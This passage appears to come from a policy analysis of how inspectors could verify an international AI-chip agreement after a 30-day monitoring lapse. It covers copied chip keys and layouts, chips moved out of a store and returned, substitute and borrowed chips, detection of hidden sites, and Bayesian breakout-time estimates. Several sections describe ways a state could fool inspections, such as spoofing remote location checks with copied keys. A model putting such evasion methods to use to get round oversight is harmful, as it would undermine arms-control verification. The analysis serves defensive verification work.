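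None of these checks would reveal an attack that read the keys through a software flaw. They would also not reveal whether the host state had studied a chip that was never on the register, such as one it smuggled in or bought before the agreement. A full count with no damaged chips is therefore only weak evidence that nobody copied anything.

### How much a copied layout would help

A state with a perfect copy of the H100's layout would still need advanced factories and memory to make the chip. Nvidia has the complete design but can't make the chip on its own, so it relies on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. TSMC's factories use extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest patterns on the silicon, and one Dutch company, ASML, supplies these machines. The H100 also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and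 Micron) have made nearly all of it. The United States and its allies have restricted sales of both the machines and the memory to China.

The layout would also be hard to use in another factory. Designers draw a layout to fit one manufacturer's process, including the smallest wires it can print and the spacing it needs between them. A factory with older machines would need larger features, so the copying team would have to redraw much of the chip and accept lower speed or higher power use. Before redrawing it, the team would have to turn its images into a circuit diagram, and Holler and colleagues describe their software as only an initial step towards that.

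A state with its own chip industry could still learn a lot without making an exact copy. Its designers could see how Nvidia moves data between memory and processors, connects the parts and distributes power. They could then use the same ideas in a chip suited to domestic factories and avoid some failed designs. Copying whole chips is also plausible. Woo mentions that X-ray imaging could be used to reproduce an old chip whose design files no longer exist. From the late 1960s, the Soviet Union copied IBM's mainframes, which gave it working machines and access to foreign software, though it stayed behind the United States.

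The disagreement is largely about what limits the state's chipmaking. A foreign layout could save years for a state with spare factory capacity but weak designers. It would not much increase the output of a state that has good designers but too few advanced machines and too little memory, which seems closer to China's position.

Even then, the lapse may have added little to what the state could already learn. Nvidia has sold H100s in large numbers, so a state that wanted to dissect one didn't need a lapse in monitoring to get it. Baker and colleagues also cite reports that thieves have already taken much of the leading AI chip companies' intellectual property. The loss would be more serious if the store held a new or custom chip that the state could not get anywhere else.

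A layout may be more useful for attacking the agreement's safeguards. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could save time by scanning only a chip's security module, and a host state could do the same. A weakness it found by destroying a few chips might then expose the keys in thousands of others.

### How a copied key could defeat remote checks

A copied key does not make any chip faster or help to build a new one, but it lets another device impersonate the chip. This is a particular problem for remote location checks, in which servers around the world measure how quickly a chip responds. The server uses the same random-number test as inspectors in a recount, but it also times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes t seconds, the distance d between the server and whatever signed the number can be at most

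d ≤ c × t / 2, where c is about 300,000 kilometres a second

A reply within 2 milliseconds therefore came from no more than 300 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip seem further away than it is but never closer, so the method does not require trust in the host state's network. However, it locates the key rather than the chip. If the state has copied the key, it can leave a small device in the declared data centre to answer the server while it runs the chip 2,000 kilometres away.

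The state would need one copied key for each chip it wanted to hide, so a single stolen key matters little compared with a thousand. Inspectors on site could still identify the chips by their physical fingerprints. The copied keys become a danger after the recount, if inspectors leave and rely on remote checks again.

Copied keys also weaken evidence about the past. Suppose a chip's signed activity log shows no use during the lapse. A state with the key could have written and signed that log itself, with any dates it chose. Inspectors can still rely on signed records they received before monitoring stopped, but a log the host state hands over afterwards is much weaker evidence.

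### What inspectors can replace

Inspectors may never learn whether anyone copied the keys, but they can make any copies useless. Baker and colleagues note that cryptographic systems commonly allow key revocation, so a stolen key need not be a permanent weakness. The inspectors would remove the old public keys from the list their servers accept. Each chip would then generate a new secret key internally and release only the matching public key. Inspectors should check the hardware and reinstall the firmware first, because an altered chip could leak its new key too.

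Replacing the keys would be tedious but manageable. If each of the 1,250 servers in our example took 15 minutes, the job would need about 310 hours of work, or roughly two weeks for four teams. Since the work is modest and a clean recount is such weak evidence that keys weren't copied, the sensible policy is to replace them after any serious lapse without waiting for evidence of theft.

Some chips may not accept a new key, for example if the manufacturer burned the original permanently into the silicon. Permanent start-up code causes a similar problem. Baker and colleagues note that manufacturers often can't update it electronically, so a flaw the host state found by studying it would remain after inspectors reinstalled everything else. Inspectors could then fit a separate security processor with its own key beside each chip. Scher and Thiergart discuss such add-on processors for location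 checks. They also argue that physical access can often substitute for technical methods, so inspectors could instead give up remote attestation for the affected chips and go back to cameras, seals and visits.

An agreement could also reduce the harm from copied firmware in advance. Aarne and Petrie recommend open-source security designs, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which outside experts can examine. If the code is already public, the host state gains nothing by copying it, and only the keys have to stay secret.

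There is no equivalent remedy for a copied layout. Inspectors can't recall the images or make the designers forget what they learned. Other governments can only limit what the host state does with the design, mainly by watching the factories and the supply of lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory. Scher and Thiergart consider the chip supply chain narrow enough to monitor. As long as that remains true, a state could keep a copied design secret much more easily than it could mass-produce the chips.

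## Whether chips left the store and came back

A sealed power meter that recorded no power use for 30 days would show only that no chips ran in the building. The host state could have driven some of the 10,000 chips to another site, run or studied them there, and put them back before the inspectors returned.

### Two counts give only the net change

Over any period, the number of chips in a store follows a simple account:

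closing stock = opening stock + arrivals − departures

The inspectors counted 10,000 chips before the lapse and 10,000 after it, so arrivals must equal departures, but the counts don't show how many of each there were. There could have been none, 1,000, or 10,000 if the state emptied the building and refilled it. There could also have been 4,000 if the state took away the same 1,000 chips and returned them on four separate weekends.

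Identifying the chips helps a little. If every key and fingerprint matches the register, the inspectors can apply the equation to each chip separately and learn that any chip that left has come back, but they still don't know whether any left.

The length of the lapse limits how much computing the chips could do while away. If the state sent 1,000 chips away and lost five days to packing, driving and installation, they could perform about 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP in the other 25 days at 40% utilisation, slightly less than the ban threshold. With 2,000 chips, the total would exceed the threshold by about 70%. But 1,000 chips would reach the MIRI draft's lower limit for further training of existing models, 10^23 FLOP, in about three days, so a trip of little more than a week could be enough for a violation.

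A state that can run the chips where they are stored has little reason to move them. It has more reason if the store doesn't have enough power to run them, if the state wants to combine them with others at an undeclared site, or if a sealed meter is still recording in the building, since the meter makes the chips harder to use there.

### Round trips, substitutes and loans

If the same chips leave the store and come back before the recount, the count will be right, the keys will match and the chips will work. The chips may carry faint signs of use, but these would look much the same whether the chips had run in the store or 500 kilometres away. A server in the wrong slot would suggest that someone had taken it out, but the operator could say this was for maintenance.

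If the state keeps 1,000 chips and fills their places with substitutes, only 9,000 of the registered chips are in the store, and inspectors can still find the substitutes by checking a large enough sample. The substitutes could be dummies or working chips that the state never declared. Working chips would pass every performance test, so inspectors could identify them only by their keys and fingerprints.

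If inspectors count two stores on different days, a state can also lend chips from one to hide a shortage in the other. Say that the host state has a second store, which should hold 5,000 chips, and that it has moved 1,000 of them to a secret site. It borrows 1,000 chips from the first store for the count at the second, then returns them before the inspectors reach the first. The inspectors have counted 15,000 chips, but the two stores really hold 14,000 between them. In general,

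counted total = true total + chips counted twice

| What the state did | Count | Keys and fingerprints | Performance tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round trip | Correct | All match | Pass |
| Kept chips and left dummies | Correct | Do not match | Fail |
| Kept chips and left undeclared real ones | Correct | Do not match | Pass |
| Lent chips to another store | Correct at both, if inspectors visit one after the other | Do not match at the store that borrowed | Pass |

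Borrowed chips are most useful to a violator when the register contains only serial numbers, because someone could relabel them to match. If the register contains keys or fingerprints, inspectors can recognise a borrowed chip as they would any other substitute.

A lapse at one store can also cast doubt on counts at others. If inspectors visited the second store during the 30 days when nobody was watching the first, some of the chips they saw there may have been on loan from the first. They should repeat that count unless they recorded the chips' keys at the time, in which case they can compare those keys with the first store's register. A match would prove that a chip from the first store was at the second store on a known date, which is better evidence of movement than a recount of the first store could provide.

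### Inspecting several stores at once

A nuclear plant that is short of material can use the same trick, borrowing some from another plant for the day of the inspection. Inspectors counter this with simultaneous inspections, in which they visit several facilities in a state at the same time, or close enough in time that the operators can't move material between them.

The inspectors only have to stop movement at every store before anyone can complete a transfer, and can then count for as long as they need. For two stores 100 kilometres apart, the teams would have to close the doors within a few hours of each other.

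Inspecting every store at once could be difficult under the MIRI draft. The draft's example of adequate access is that inspectors can reach any declared cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Teams going to the most remote stores would have to leave well before the others, which could warn the host state. In a challenge inspection, inspectors may watch the site during the 24 hours that the state has to let them in, and officials from another state may search people and vehicles leaving it. The draft has no provision for searching arriving vehicles, which could be bringing borrowed chips to the store. Inspectors could get around this by naming every store in the country at once, so that vehicles carrying the chips could be searched as they left the lending store.

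The annual limit of 20 challenge inspections might then become a problem. If each store counts as a separate inspection, recounting a state with 20 stores would use up the year's allowance in one day. The recount would be better treated as part of the routine monitoring of declared facilities, to which the limit does not apply. The draft also lets its technical body require a state to consolidate its chips into fewer facilities, which would make simultaneous inspection easier.

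The draft's ban on rotating chips among sites to defeat monitoring covers only stocks below 16 H100-equivalents, which owners may keep outside declared facilities. Declared stores come under the transfer rules instead, so an unapproved round trip breaks the agreement even if the chips never ran, and inspectors don't have to prove why the state moved them. The exception is an emergency, when a state may move chips for safety or security reasons and report the move as soon as practicable. The technical body then verifies that the move happened as reported. If a witness said after a lapse that 1,000 chips had left the store, the host state might claim that it had moved them because of a flood. Inspectors should ask about emergency transfers before the recount, so that the state can't invent one afterwards.

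### Records, images and witnesses

Inspectors could track arrivals and departures by watching the doors. Scher and colleagues describe a precedent in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which let inspectors monitor the gates of former missile factories around the clock for 13 years. They could weigh any departing vehicle large enough to hold a missile, and sometimes X-ray it. Chips are much harder to check this way. A server with eight chips fits in a van and a single chip fits in a rucksack, so inspectors would have to search almost everything that left. In our example, inspectors were also absent during the lapse, so they would have to look for evidence elsewhere.

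A few lorries could move 1,000 chips. Once packed, the chips would fill 125 servers weighing about 130 kilograms each, or some 16 tonnes in total. The move might leave a haulage company's invoice and toll-road photographs of number plates. But the host state and its companies would hold most of these records, and an army convoy might not leave any. The MIRI draft gives inspectors timely access to transport hubs and records while states are first consolidating their chips. Negotiators would have to extend that right explicitly for it to apply after a lapse.

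Customs records are more trustworthy if the chips crossed a border, because another government would hold some of the records. A careful violator would avoid creating such records by keeping the chips inside the country.

Satellite images might show lorries at the loading door. Like the images of vehicles near the tunnels at Isfahan, they would show that the state could have moved something, but not what. Images without lorries are also weak evidence that nothing left, since workers could load a few lorries in the hours between two satellite passes.

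Witnesses are probably the best hope of finding out whether chips left and came back, because people have to remove the servers, drive them elsewhere, install them and later return them. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as very useful to international inspectors for clusters of any size down to 16 H100-equivalents, and interviews as somewhat useful but not reliable enough to depend on. These ratings are the team's own judgements, and no AI agreement has tested them. Each witness may also know very little. A driver might remember the route but not know what was in the crates, so inspectors might need a second witness from the store or the destination.

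### Looking for the site that received them

Chips that ran elsewhere needed a building with power and cooling. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory conclude that outsiders can mostly detect such facilities down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size.

The difference comes mainly from the cooling equipment:

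| Capacity in H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Cooling equipment outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, also common on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | About 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container |

A facility for 10,000 chips fits in about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A row of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building therefore looks odd, though a chiller beside a medium-sized building does not.

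Electricity records have the same weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts. Investigators could look at each of these, although smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also draw a lot of power around the clock. The estimate for data centres above 0.1 megawatts is 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much electricity as the smaller ones.

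The 10,000 figure rests on thin evidence from a single open-source project, in which software searched satellite images for data centres. The software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller facilities and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public research shows.

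Concealment makes the problem much worse. A state can generate its own power, for example, so that grid records show nothing unusual. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that outsiders could not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000. They call this range very uncertain and say that researchers have not studied concealment enough. By one count they cite, manufacturers have produced 20.2 million leading AI chips, and researchers have traced 15.7 million of them to an owner. Further tracing would probably leave around a million unaccounted for, which is a rough and not very reassuring upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

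Our store is therefore at the limit. Satellites would have had a good chance of showing the site if the host state had moved all 10,000 chips to one unconcealed location, but probably would not have shown it if the state had moved only 1,000.

These limits apply to facilities that stay in place during the search. A site that operated for only three weeks is harder to find in some ways, because fewer satellites will have photographed it and the state may have dismantled it before the search began. But inspectors know when the lapse started and ended and roughly how far a lorry could have driven, so they can compare images of the surrounding area from before, during and after the lapse. A row of chillers that appeared in April and was gone by May would be much more suspicious than one that had been there for years.

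If inspectors find a likely building, they can ask to go inside. According to Scher and colleagues, a large data centre is immediately recognisable from the inside. An empty hall with racks and a megawatt of cooling would show that the state could have used the chips there, but inspectors would need a record or a witness to show that it did.

### Spreading the chips over small sites

The state could avoid a conspicuous building by dividing the chips among many small ones. This would help only if chips in different places could work on the same model, and until recently it was fair to assume they could not. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, MIRI researcher Rahman (2026) modelled whether that assumption still holds.

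In the methods that Rahman studied, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while. The sites then send each other compressed summaries of their changes, average them and continue. This takes far less communication than having all the chips constantly exchange results over fast links, and an ordinary internet connection can be enough. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, compression loses some detail, and a small site has limited memory for a large model, so the same number of chips produces a weaker result.

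Rahman concludes that chips spread over small sites are still useful, though less efficient and more expensive. At the bandwidth of an ordinary connection, the hardware for a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about three times as much as in a single cluster. In the model, sites individually too small to need declaring could together exceed the MIRI draft's ban threshold.

The exact figures are uncertain, especially for the largest runs. The largest published distributed training run used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the ban threshold. The experiments behind the main efficiency estimates used no more than 16 copies of a model, and Rahman extrapolates to up to 250 times as many. Rahman's model also assumes an unlimited supply of good training data. Rahman is confident that distributed training can cross the proposed thresholds, but much less certain how good the resulting models would be.

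The time available matters more for a lapse. Rahman assumes that an evader can train for up to two years, though six months would be enough to exceed the thresholds. In our example the state has only 30 days. If it divided all 10,000 chips among small sites, lost ten days to moving and installing them, and got a third of the useful output of a single cluster, it could do the equivalent of about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, still more than twice the ban threshold. But with 16 chips at each site, it would have to equip 625 sites and empty them again within a month, which seems very hard to do in secret. Small sites are a more serious concern if the chips left for good and substitutes replaced them, because the state could then set up the sites slowly.

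Every additional site also needs people to install and maintain the equipment, and any of them might reveal it. Partly for this reason, Rahman recommends that agreements count a cluster's memory as well as its speed when deciding whether a state must declare it, as the MIRI draft's definition does. Rahman estimates that counting memory would force an evader to run about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. Rahman also recommends coordinating inspections of suspected sites, because newer training methods can continue after losing some of them. Simultaneous inspection would therefore be useful against hidden networks as well as borrowed chips.

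### How uncertain an estimate of past movements can be

Investigators have already tried to reconstruct a large secret movement of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. The median is 660,000 H100-equivalents and the 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so the top of the range is more than five times the bottom. (The unit is slightly different from the MIRI draft's, because Epoch AI, a research organisation, compares chips by their 8-bit speed.)

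The estimate combines two ways of measuring the same flow. The first starts with chips leaving legitimate supply chains. Indictments and news investigations allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted. Epoch AI lowers this figure to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undiscovered smuggling. This gives a median of about 530,000.

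In the second approach, analysts multiply the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each handles in a year, then add an allowance for chips that buyers import without a middleman. For 2024 they assume 38 to 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips. The resulting median for both years is about 700,000 chips.

Epoch AI ran thousands of simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities and took a weighted average of the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. Averaging makes the final range narrower than either original range. The narrower range is fully justified only if the two estimates have independent errors. They share some of the same cases, so the true uncertainty may be larger.

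The least certain number is the share of smuggling that becomes known. Epoch AI estimates it at between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%. Each chip known to have been smuggled could therefore represent anywhere from ten smuggled chips, at the low end of that range, to 1.25 at the high end. No one has measured the share directly, so the analysts chose their figure partly by comparison with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

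One of the cases shows how a good record of arrivals can help estimate how many chips left. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI. When Nvidia catalogued the company's equipment, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. If both figures are right and complete, the accounting equation gives about 50,000 departures, but it does not show where the chips went. Nobody has proved that they reached China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

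Investigators could calculate that gap because they had an import figure to compare with the count. After a 30-day lapse at our store, the inspectors have no independent record of arrivals or departures. A chip that left and came back would also create no gap.

The smuggling estimate is only a partial guide to what inspectors could achieve. Their problem is easier in some respects, because at most 10,000 registered chips can have left the store, for no more than 30 days. But they would have much less evidence. Reporters could interview sellers and see contracts because smugglers had to find customers and selling the chips is not illegal in China. A government moving its own chips needs no customers and need not cross a border. Epoch AI could also extrapolate from known cases, while inspectors have no record of past round trips to estimate from how often they go undetected. Smuggled chips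 also stay in China, where someone may photograph them a year later, but chips that made a round trip are back in their racks before the inspectors start looking.

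## How the remaining uncertainty should enter a breakout estimate

Even after a clean recount, other governments cannot tell an honest host state from one that used the 10,000 chips and put them all back. How worried they should be depends on how probable they think secret use was and how much sooner it would let the state reach a prohibited capability. Nobody has measured most of these quantities, so the probabilities in this example are invented, but working through them shows which unknowns matter.

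### What a clean recount should do to belief

Suppose that just before the recount, a government thinks there is a 90% chance that the host state left the chips alone. It thinks there is a 5% chance that the state used the chips, in the store or elsewhere, and put the same ones back, and a 5% chance that the state kept some chips and left fakes in their place.

The government then has to estimate how often each kind of state would get a clean result. An honest state would get one, say, 99% of the time, with clerical errors and false alarms accounting for the other 1%. A state that put the same chips back would also pass 99% of the time, since the inspectors would be examining the same chips. If the inspectors planned the recount to accept a 5% risk of missing fakes, a state that left fakes would pass only 5% of the time.

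Bayes' rule combines these numbers. The government multiplies each starting probability (the prior) by the chance of a clean result, then divides by the sum of the three products, which is 0.943:

| What the host state did | Before the recount | Chance of a clean result | After a clean recount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the chips alone | 90% | 0.99 | 94.5% |
| Used them, or removed and returned them | 5% | 0.99 | 5.2% |
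| Kept some and left fakes | 5% | 0.05 | 0.3% |

A clean recount nearly rules out lasting removal. It is about 20 times as probable if the state was honest as if it left fakes, and this likelihood ratio raises the odds of honesty over lasting removal from 18 to 1 to about 356 to 1. A clean recount is equally probable under honesty and temporary use, so the odds of honesty over temporary use stay at 18 to 1. The probability of temporary use rises slightly, because it and honesty share the probability that lasting removal loses. A larger sample would not help separate honesty from temporary use, since even a perfect recount would leave those odds at 18 to 1.

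A failed recount would be much more informative. With the same numbers, it would raise the probability of lasting removal from 5% to 83%. There would still be a 16% chance that the state was honest and the failure was an error, so inspectors should re-examine the failed units before anyone makes an accusation.

### Why governments can agree on the recount and still disagree

The 5.2% depends almost entirely on the prior, and governments will start from different priors. An ally of the host state might assign a 99% probability to honesty and 0.5% each to temporary use and lasting removal. A rival might assign 50%, 30% and 20% to the same three possibilities.

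| Government | Temporary use, before and after | Lasting removal, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0.5% → 0.5% | 0.5% → 0.03% |
| The government above | 5% → 5.2% | 5% → 0.3% |
| Rival | 30% → 37% | 20% → 1.2% |

All three accept the inspectors' findings. The findings bring them close together on lasting removal, which even the rival now thinks unlikely. But the rival is still more than 70 times as suspicious as the ally about temporary use, and further counting would not narrow that gap.

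The way monitoring ended should affect the prior. Suppose there was a 1% chance that the host state was planning a violation that month. If a state planning a violation would expel the inspectors half the time, and any other state would expel them 2% of the time over an unrelated dispute, then an expulsion raises the chance of a planned violation from 1% to about 20%. If instead a flood cut the power to the cameras, the chance stays near 1%, because floods are equally likely to hit honest and dishonest states. The circumstances of the lapse could therefore matter more than anything the inspectors find in the store. But governments should count this evidence only once, so a government that has already raised its prior because of the expulsion shouldn't raise it again because the recount failed to reassure it.

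To move the odds between honesty and temporary use, inspectors need evidence that is more probable under one than the other, such as a reading from a sealed power meter. Suppose the 5.2% probability of temporary use is split equally between use inside the store and use elsewhere by chips that left and came back. Suppose also that the meter recorded almost no power use, which would happen 98% of the time if no chips ran in the building and 1% of the time if they did. The probability of use inside the store then falls from 2.6% to about 0.03%, while the probability of a round trip, which the meter can't detect, rises slightly to about 2.7%. The total probability of temporary use falls by about half, and nearly all of what remains is the possibility that chips left through the loading door and came back.

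### From belief to breakout time

A 5% chance of secret use may be trivial or alarming, depending on what the state could do with the results. Breakout time can be written as

T = S + max(0, R − H) / (N × F × u)

S is the set-up time before hidden chips can start work. R is the computation that the prohibited capability requires, and H is the head start, meaning the prohibited computation completed during the lapse. N is the number of hidden chips, F is each chip's peak speed and u is their utilisation. The "max" prevents the remaining computation from falling below zero, so breakout time is never shorter than the set-up time.

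If we ignore set-up for now and suppose that the state has 2,000 undeclared H100-equivalents running at 40% utilisation, those chips perform about 6.8 × 10^22 FLOP a day. If the state ran all the stored chips throughout the 30-day lapse, its head start is about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. If it instead kept 1,000 of the stored chips and left fakes in their place, it has no head start but has 3,000 hidden chips, including the 2,000 it never declared.

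| Computation required | No violation during the lapse | Full head start | 1,000 chips kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (the MIRI draft's ban threshold) | 15 days | 0 days | 10 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 146 days | 0 days | 98 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1,463 days | 1,313 days | 975 days |

The head start is a fixed amount of finished work. Running 10,000 chips for 30 days does as much as running 2,000 chips for 150 days, so it shortens any project by up to 150 days. That is all of a short project and about a tenth of a four-year one. Keeping extra chips speeds up all later work. With 3,000 chips rather than 2,000, any project takes two-thirds as long, which saves 488 days on the largest run in the table but only five on the smallest. The two violations save the same amount of time on a project that would otherwise take 450 days (about 3 × 10^25 FLOP). The head start saves more time on smaller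 projects.

The MIRI draft's ban threshold is far below 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so at the level that matters most for the treaty, a clean recount rules out only the less useful of the two violations.

The size of the hidden stock also matters. Speed and utilisation cancel out if they are the same for both sets of chips, which leaves a simple rule:

days saved = chips in the store × days of the lapse / hidden chips

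If the state already had 300,000 hidden chips, the same head start would save it only one day. Such a state gains almost nothing from misusing a store of 10,000 chips, and governments that suspect a hidden stockpile of that size should worry about the stockpile. The lapse matters most when the state has few chips outside the agreement.

The full head start is close to the most the state could have achieved. It counts in the formula only if the state used it to train the model it wants, saved a copy, and can continue training on the hidden chips. Many small models trained separately would not add up to one large one. Few governments would commit to a four-year training run, so the 1,463-day figure is better read as a sign that 2,000 chips are too few for the job than as a realistic timeline.

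A breakout estimate should use different set-up times, S, for a state that still has to train a model and one that finished training during the lapse. A state that still has to train needs a secret training site. If that site takes 60 days to prepare, a run of 10^24 FLOP would be finished after 75 days. A state that has already trained its model only needs somewhere to run it, and 16 H100s might be enough for that, so its set-up could take a few days. Using 60 days for both would make the head start appear to save only 15 days.

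### Where copied designs and keys enter

Copied keys can increase the number of hidden chips after the recount. With 500 copied keys, the state could defeat remote location checks and move 500 declared chips to a secret site. That would bring the hidden total to 2,500 chips and shorten the run of 10^26 FLOP from 1,463 days to about 1,170. The keys also delay detection, because the register still looks correct. If inspectors replace the keys during the recount, later estimates can leave out both effects.

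A copied layout can add chips only once a factory can make them. Suppose the layout lets the state start secret production after two years, at 100 H100-equivalents a month, and each new chip joins the run immediately. A run of 10^26 FLOP would then finish after about 1,243 days, 220 days earlier than without the new chips. A run of 10^24 FLOP would finish long before the first new chip was made. Copied layouts therefore matter only for estimates that look several years ahead, and even then the factory is more uncertain than the layout.

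Copied firmware could matter if it helped the state disable limits built into the declared chips. At breakout, the state could then add those chips to its hidden ones, which could raise N from 2,000 to 12,000. This would be a much bigger change than any other in this section, but it would happen in view of inspectors if they were monitoring the declared chips.

### Assuming a hidden stock that nobody has seen

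The formula needs a value for N, but inspectors have not counted the hidden chips. Analysts of Iran's nuclear programme face the same problem with centrifuges made after the IAEA stopped monitoring production in 2021.

Iran Watch starts from the number of advanced centrifuges that inspectors saw installed at declared sites, which rose by about 13,300 between February 2021 and May 2025. Iran probably made at least that many. If it also made and stored another 10%, which is Iran Watch's explicit assumption, it would have 1,334 spare machines. A hidden plant with slightly more, 1,566 centrifuges, would need about as much floor space as an ice-hockey rink.

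Iran Watch then estimates how quickly such a plant could make fuel for five weapons. With 1,566 centrifuges, it would take at least 992 days starting from natural uranium, but 29 days starting from uranium already enriched to as much as 60%. Only about 3% of the enrichment work remains at that point, so the existing stock is a head start in the formula's sense.

The comparison also shows that the number of hidden machines matters less when the head start is larger. On Iran Watch's performance figures, the 1,334 spare centrifuges alone would need about 34 days to finish enriching the 60% material. That time would be about 67 days if the true surplus was 5%, and about 17 days if it was 20%. Starting from natural uranium, the same range of assumptions gives 1.6 to 6.4 years. For a chip agreement, an analyst who suspects a nearly complete head start therefore can't take much comfort from a low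 estimate of the hidden stock.

Iran Watch handles doubt about the uranium more simply, by recalculating how many weapons Iran could make from half the stock. The number it could make from the 60% material falls from 12 to six, but the time needed for five doesn't change, because half the stock is still more than five weapons require. Uncertainty about a quantity affects a breakout estimate only if the plausible range includes the amount the state needs.

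All these times exclude building the plant, installing the machines and making the finished weapon. Before the June 2025 strikes, analysts expected that last step to take between a few months and two years. Even a correct estimate of 34 days for enrichment could therefore be badly misleading about when Iran would have a bomb. Estimates for AI have a similar gap if a state must do more than finish a training run, for example if it needs months of further testing before it dares to use the model.

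*AI 2040*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has to make a comparable assumption about chips. It describes an agreement between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040, a scenario the group calls a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a writer of some of the scenario's text, the supplement on covert projects estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips, mainly because most are in enormous data centres and sales records lead to many of the others.

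The plan then assumes the worst case, that China has hidden the other 1.5% of the chips and is using them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project calculates that the hidden chips would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves very rapidly. The agreement should therefore achieve its purpose within about a decade, before the hidden chips can produce one.

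A decade is much longer than the times in the table above because the target is different. A training run of 10^26 FLOP is one step towards an intelligence explosion, which would require a long programme of research and many such runs. By the count that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, manufacturers have made 20.2 million leading AI chips, and 1.5% of those is about 300,000. If each equals one H100, they could complete 10^26 FLOP in about ten days. A breakout estimate that doesn't state its target could therefore be wrong by a factor of several hundred, even without any uncertainty about hidden chips.

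The long target also makes a single lapse look less serious. Suppose monitoring failed for 30 days at stores holding a million chips, and China used all of them. That would equal 100 days of work by 300,000 hidden chips, or less than 3% of a decade. This comparison assumes that progress is proportional to computation. If the million chips let China run one experiment that its hidden cluster could never run, the lapse could advance its work by more than 100 days.

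### How much time other governments have to respond

A breakout succeeds only if it finishes before other governments detect it and act, so a lapse matters if it leaves them too little time. If they need 100 days, they would act 46 days before the 146-day run of 10^25 FLOP in the table finishes. With 1,000 kept chips, the run would finish about two days before they could act, and with a full head start it would finish before they began to respond.

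*Agreements Have a Clock*, a 2026 paper by Texas A&M University economist Gan, models how this response window changes during an agreement. It considers two countries that both stop improving their AI. One is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumed work on the first day.

Both countries continue to acquire chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that their computing capacity doubles every six months. A secret project that starts later begins with the same AI but many more chips. Its catch-up time falls to 8.61 months if it starts after a year and 5.74 months if it starts after two. An observer who compared only the two countries' AI systems would see the same gap throughout.

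A shorter window makes cheating harder to deter. Gan measures monitoring by m, the average rate at which it would produce findings each month if a country were cheating. The chance of catching a cheat within a window of w months is

1 − e^(−m × w)

To keep that chance constant as w shrinks, the countries must raise m, which costs money. In Gan's main example, they will pay for at most 0.056 findings a month, which deters cheating only while the window is at least 6.89 months. The window falls below that after 18.9 months, and from then on neither country would choose to pay for enough monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the 18.9 months to 31.8, while doubling it makes an agreement impossible.

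Gan's deterrence standard can be met even when a breakout would probably succeed. At the threshold, a country that cheats has a 32% chance of being caught in time and a 68% chance of succeeding. Cheating is still unattractive because a country that is caught ends up in a race that both countries would rather avoid. A government that wanted to limit the chance of a successful breakout to 10% would need about 0.19 findings a month at the start of the pause, more than three times what the countries in the example will pay for.

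Gan does not model a lapse, but the formula can accommodate one. If monitoring is off for the first month of a breakout, the other side has one month less to find it. That is equivalent to taking a month longer to respond, which Gan does calculate. A one-month delay moves the end of the workable period from 18.9 months to 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it to 10.9. A 30-day lapse might therefore make cheating worthwhile in the agreement's second year even if it would not have in the first.

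Most of these dates depend on numbers that Gan chose for illustration, including what each country gains from cooperating. The model also counts a breakout as successful once the secret project passes the paused leader, even briefly. In Gan's calculation, a leader that paused for 36 months would still reach the final milestone first, so anyone who thinks only the final milestone matters would not consider that breakout decisive.

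The general result is more robust, though it depends on computing capacity growing during the pause. The window in Gan's model would not shrink if an agreement also stopped the production of new chips. The window would be short from the start if the two countries were more alike. For example, a rival six months behind but with equal computing capacity would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

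### Worst case, best estimate or full distribution

An analyst has to turn these possibilities into an estimate a government can use. The run of 10^25 FLOP takes 146 days if the host state was honest, 98 days if it kept 1,000 chips, and no time if it has the full head start.

After the recount, there is about a 95% chance that the breakout time is 146 days and up to a 5% chance that the state has already finished. The simplest summary, a single best estimate, obscures the second possibility. Averaging the three times, weighted by their probabilities, gives about 138 days, which makes that possibility look like a difference of about a week. Using the most likely value, 146 days, hides it completely.

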